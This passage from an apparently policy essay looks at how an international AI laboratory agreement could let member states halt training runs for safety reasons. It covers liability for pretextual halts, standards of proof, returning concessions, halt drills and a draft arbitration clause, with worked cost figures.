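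Drafters can address those other fears, which could also deter halts. A member that learned from a spy that someone had stolen the model's weights should be able to show its evidence to the arbitrators alone. Greengarden suggests that several states request an inspection jointly, so that none stands out as a target for retaliation. Two or three members could halt a run together for the same reason, as long as the agreement did not require joint action.

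Greengarden also quotes the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker's warning that requests for challenge inspections become more politically charged the longer the inspections go unused. Halts could acquire the same stigma. If each of the nine members stopped the computers for one hour a year as a drill, the Laboratory would lose about $3.75 million annually but would at least confirm that the switches worked.

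### Protecting honest members

The founders could keep review but make governments less afraid of it. They could first write the presumption of good faith into the agreement, since arbitrators might otherwise follow the European Court of Human Rights in moving away from it. If a written presumption reduced the chance of a wrongful finding from 10 to 2 per cent, the expected award in the example would fall from $28.5 million to $5.7 million. The presumption would also benefit dishonest members, so the agreement should require the halting government to give the arbitrators its records of the decision.

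The founders could also make a member liable only if its safety concern is proven to be a pretext, meaning that it did not actually consider the run a serious safety risk. Canada would then owe nothing for misreading its safety evaluation, while South Korea might still have to pay for the halt that ended with a chip contract. Australia, which refused to look at new test results, could escape liability because it may never have lied. A renewal rule would deal with this by requiring the halting member to confirm every fourteen days that it had examined any new results and still considered the run dangerous. An honest member could do this easily, and a false confirmation would be strong evidence of pretext.

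A high standard of proof makes dishonest members harder to deter, so the size of the remedy matters. In the example, the dishonest member would gain $185 million from the halt. If it only had to pay for the other members' $285 million in losses, the halt would be worthwhile unless the chance of proving the pretext was above about 65 per cent. If it also had to return the $200 million in concessions, that threshold would fall to about 38 per cent. Requiring the member to return its gains therefore lets the founders protect honest members with a high standard of proof and still discourage halts used as bargaining leverage.

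The agreement could also say that no legal ruling restarts training by itself. Arbitrators who misjudged a government's honesty could then cost it money, but they could not cause an accident. The founders would give up little, because awards usually come too late to restart a run. However, the rule would help a rich member that was willing to pay $3.65 billion a year for delay. To prevent an endless halt, the agreement could let independent engineers decide, after a finding of abuse, whether the run was safe to resume.

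A clause that combined these protections might read:

> Arbitrators shall presume that a member that suspends a run acts in good faith. The member shall bear the other members' costs only if they prove that it did not consider the run a serious safety risk. In that case, it shall also return any concession it obtained for ending the suspension. No ruling under this Article shall by itself restart a run.

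A small state might still find a $285 million award too great a risk. The founders could reassure it by limiting its liability to what it gained from the halt, so that a member that accepted no concessions would owe nothing. But the dishonest member in the example would then find a halt worthwhile unless the chance of proving the pretext was above 92.5 per cent. The limit would also remove any threat of an award against a member that asked for nothing and halted the project to let its own AI companies catch up.
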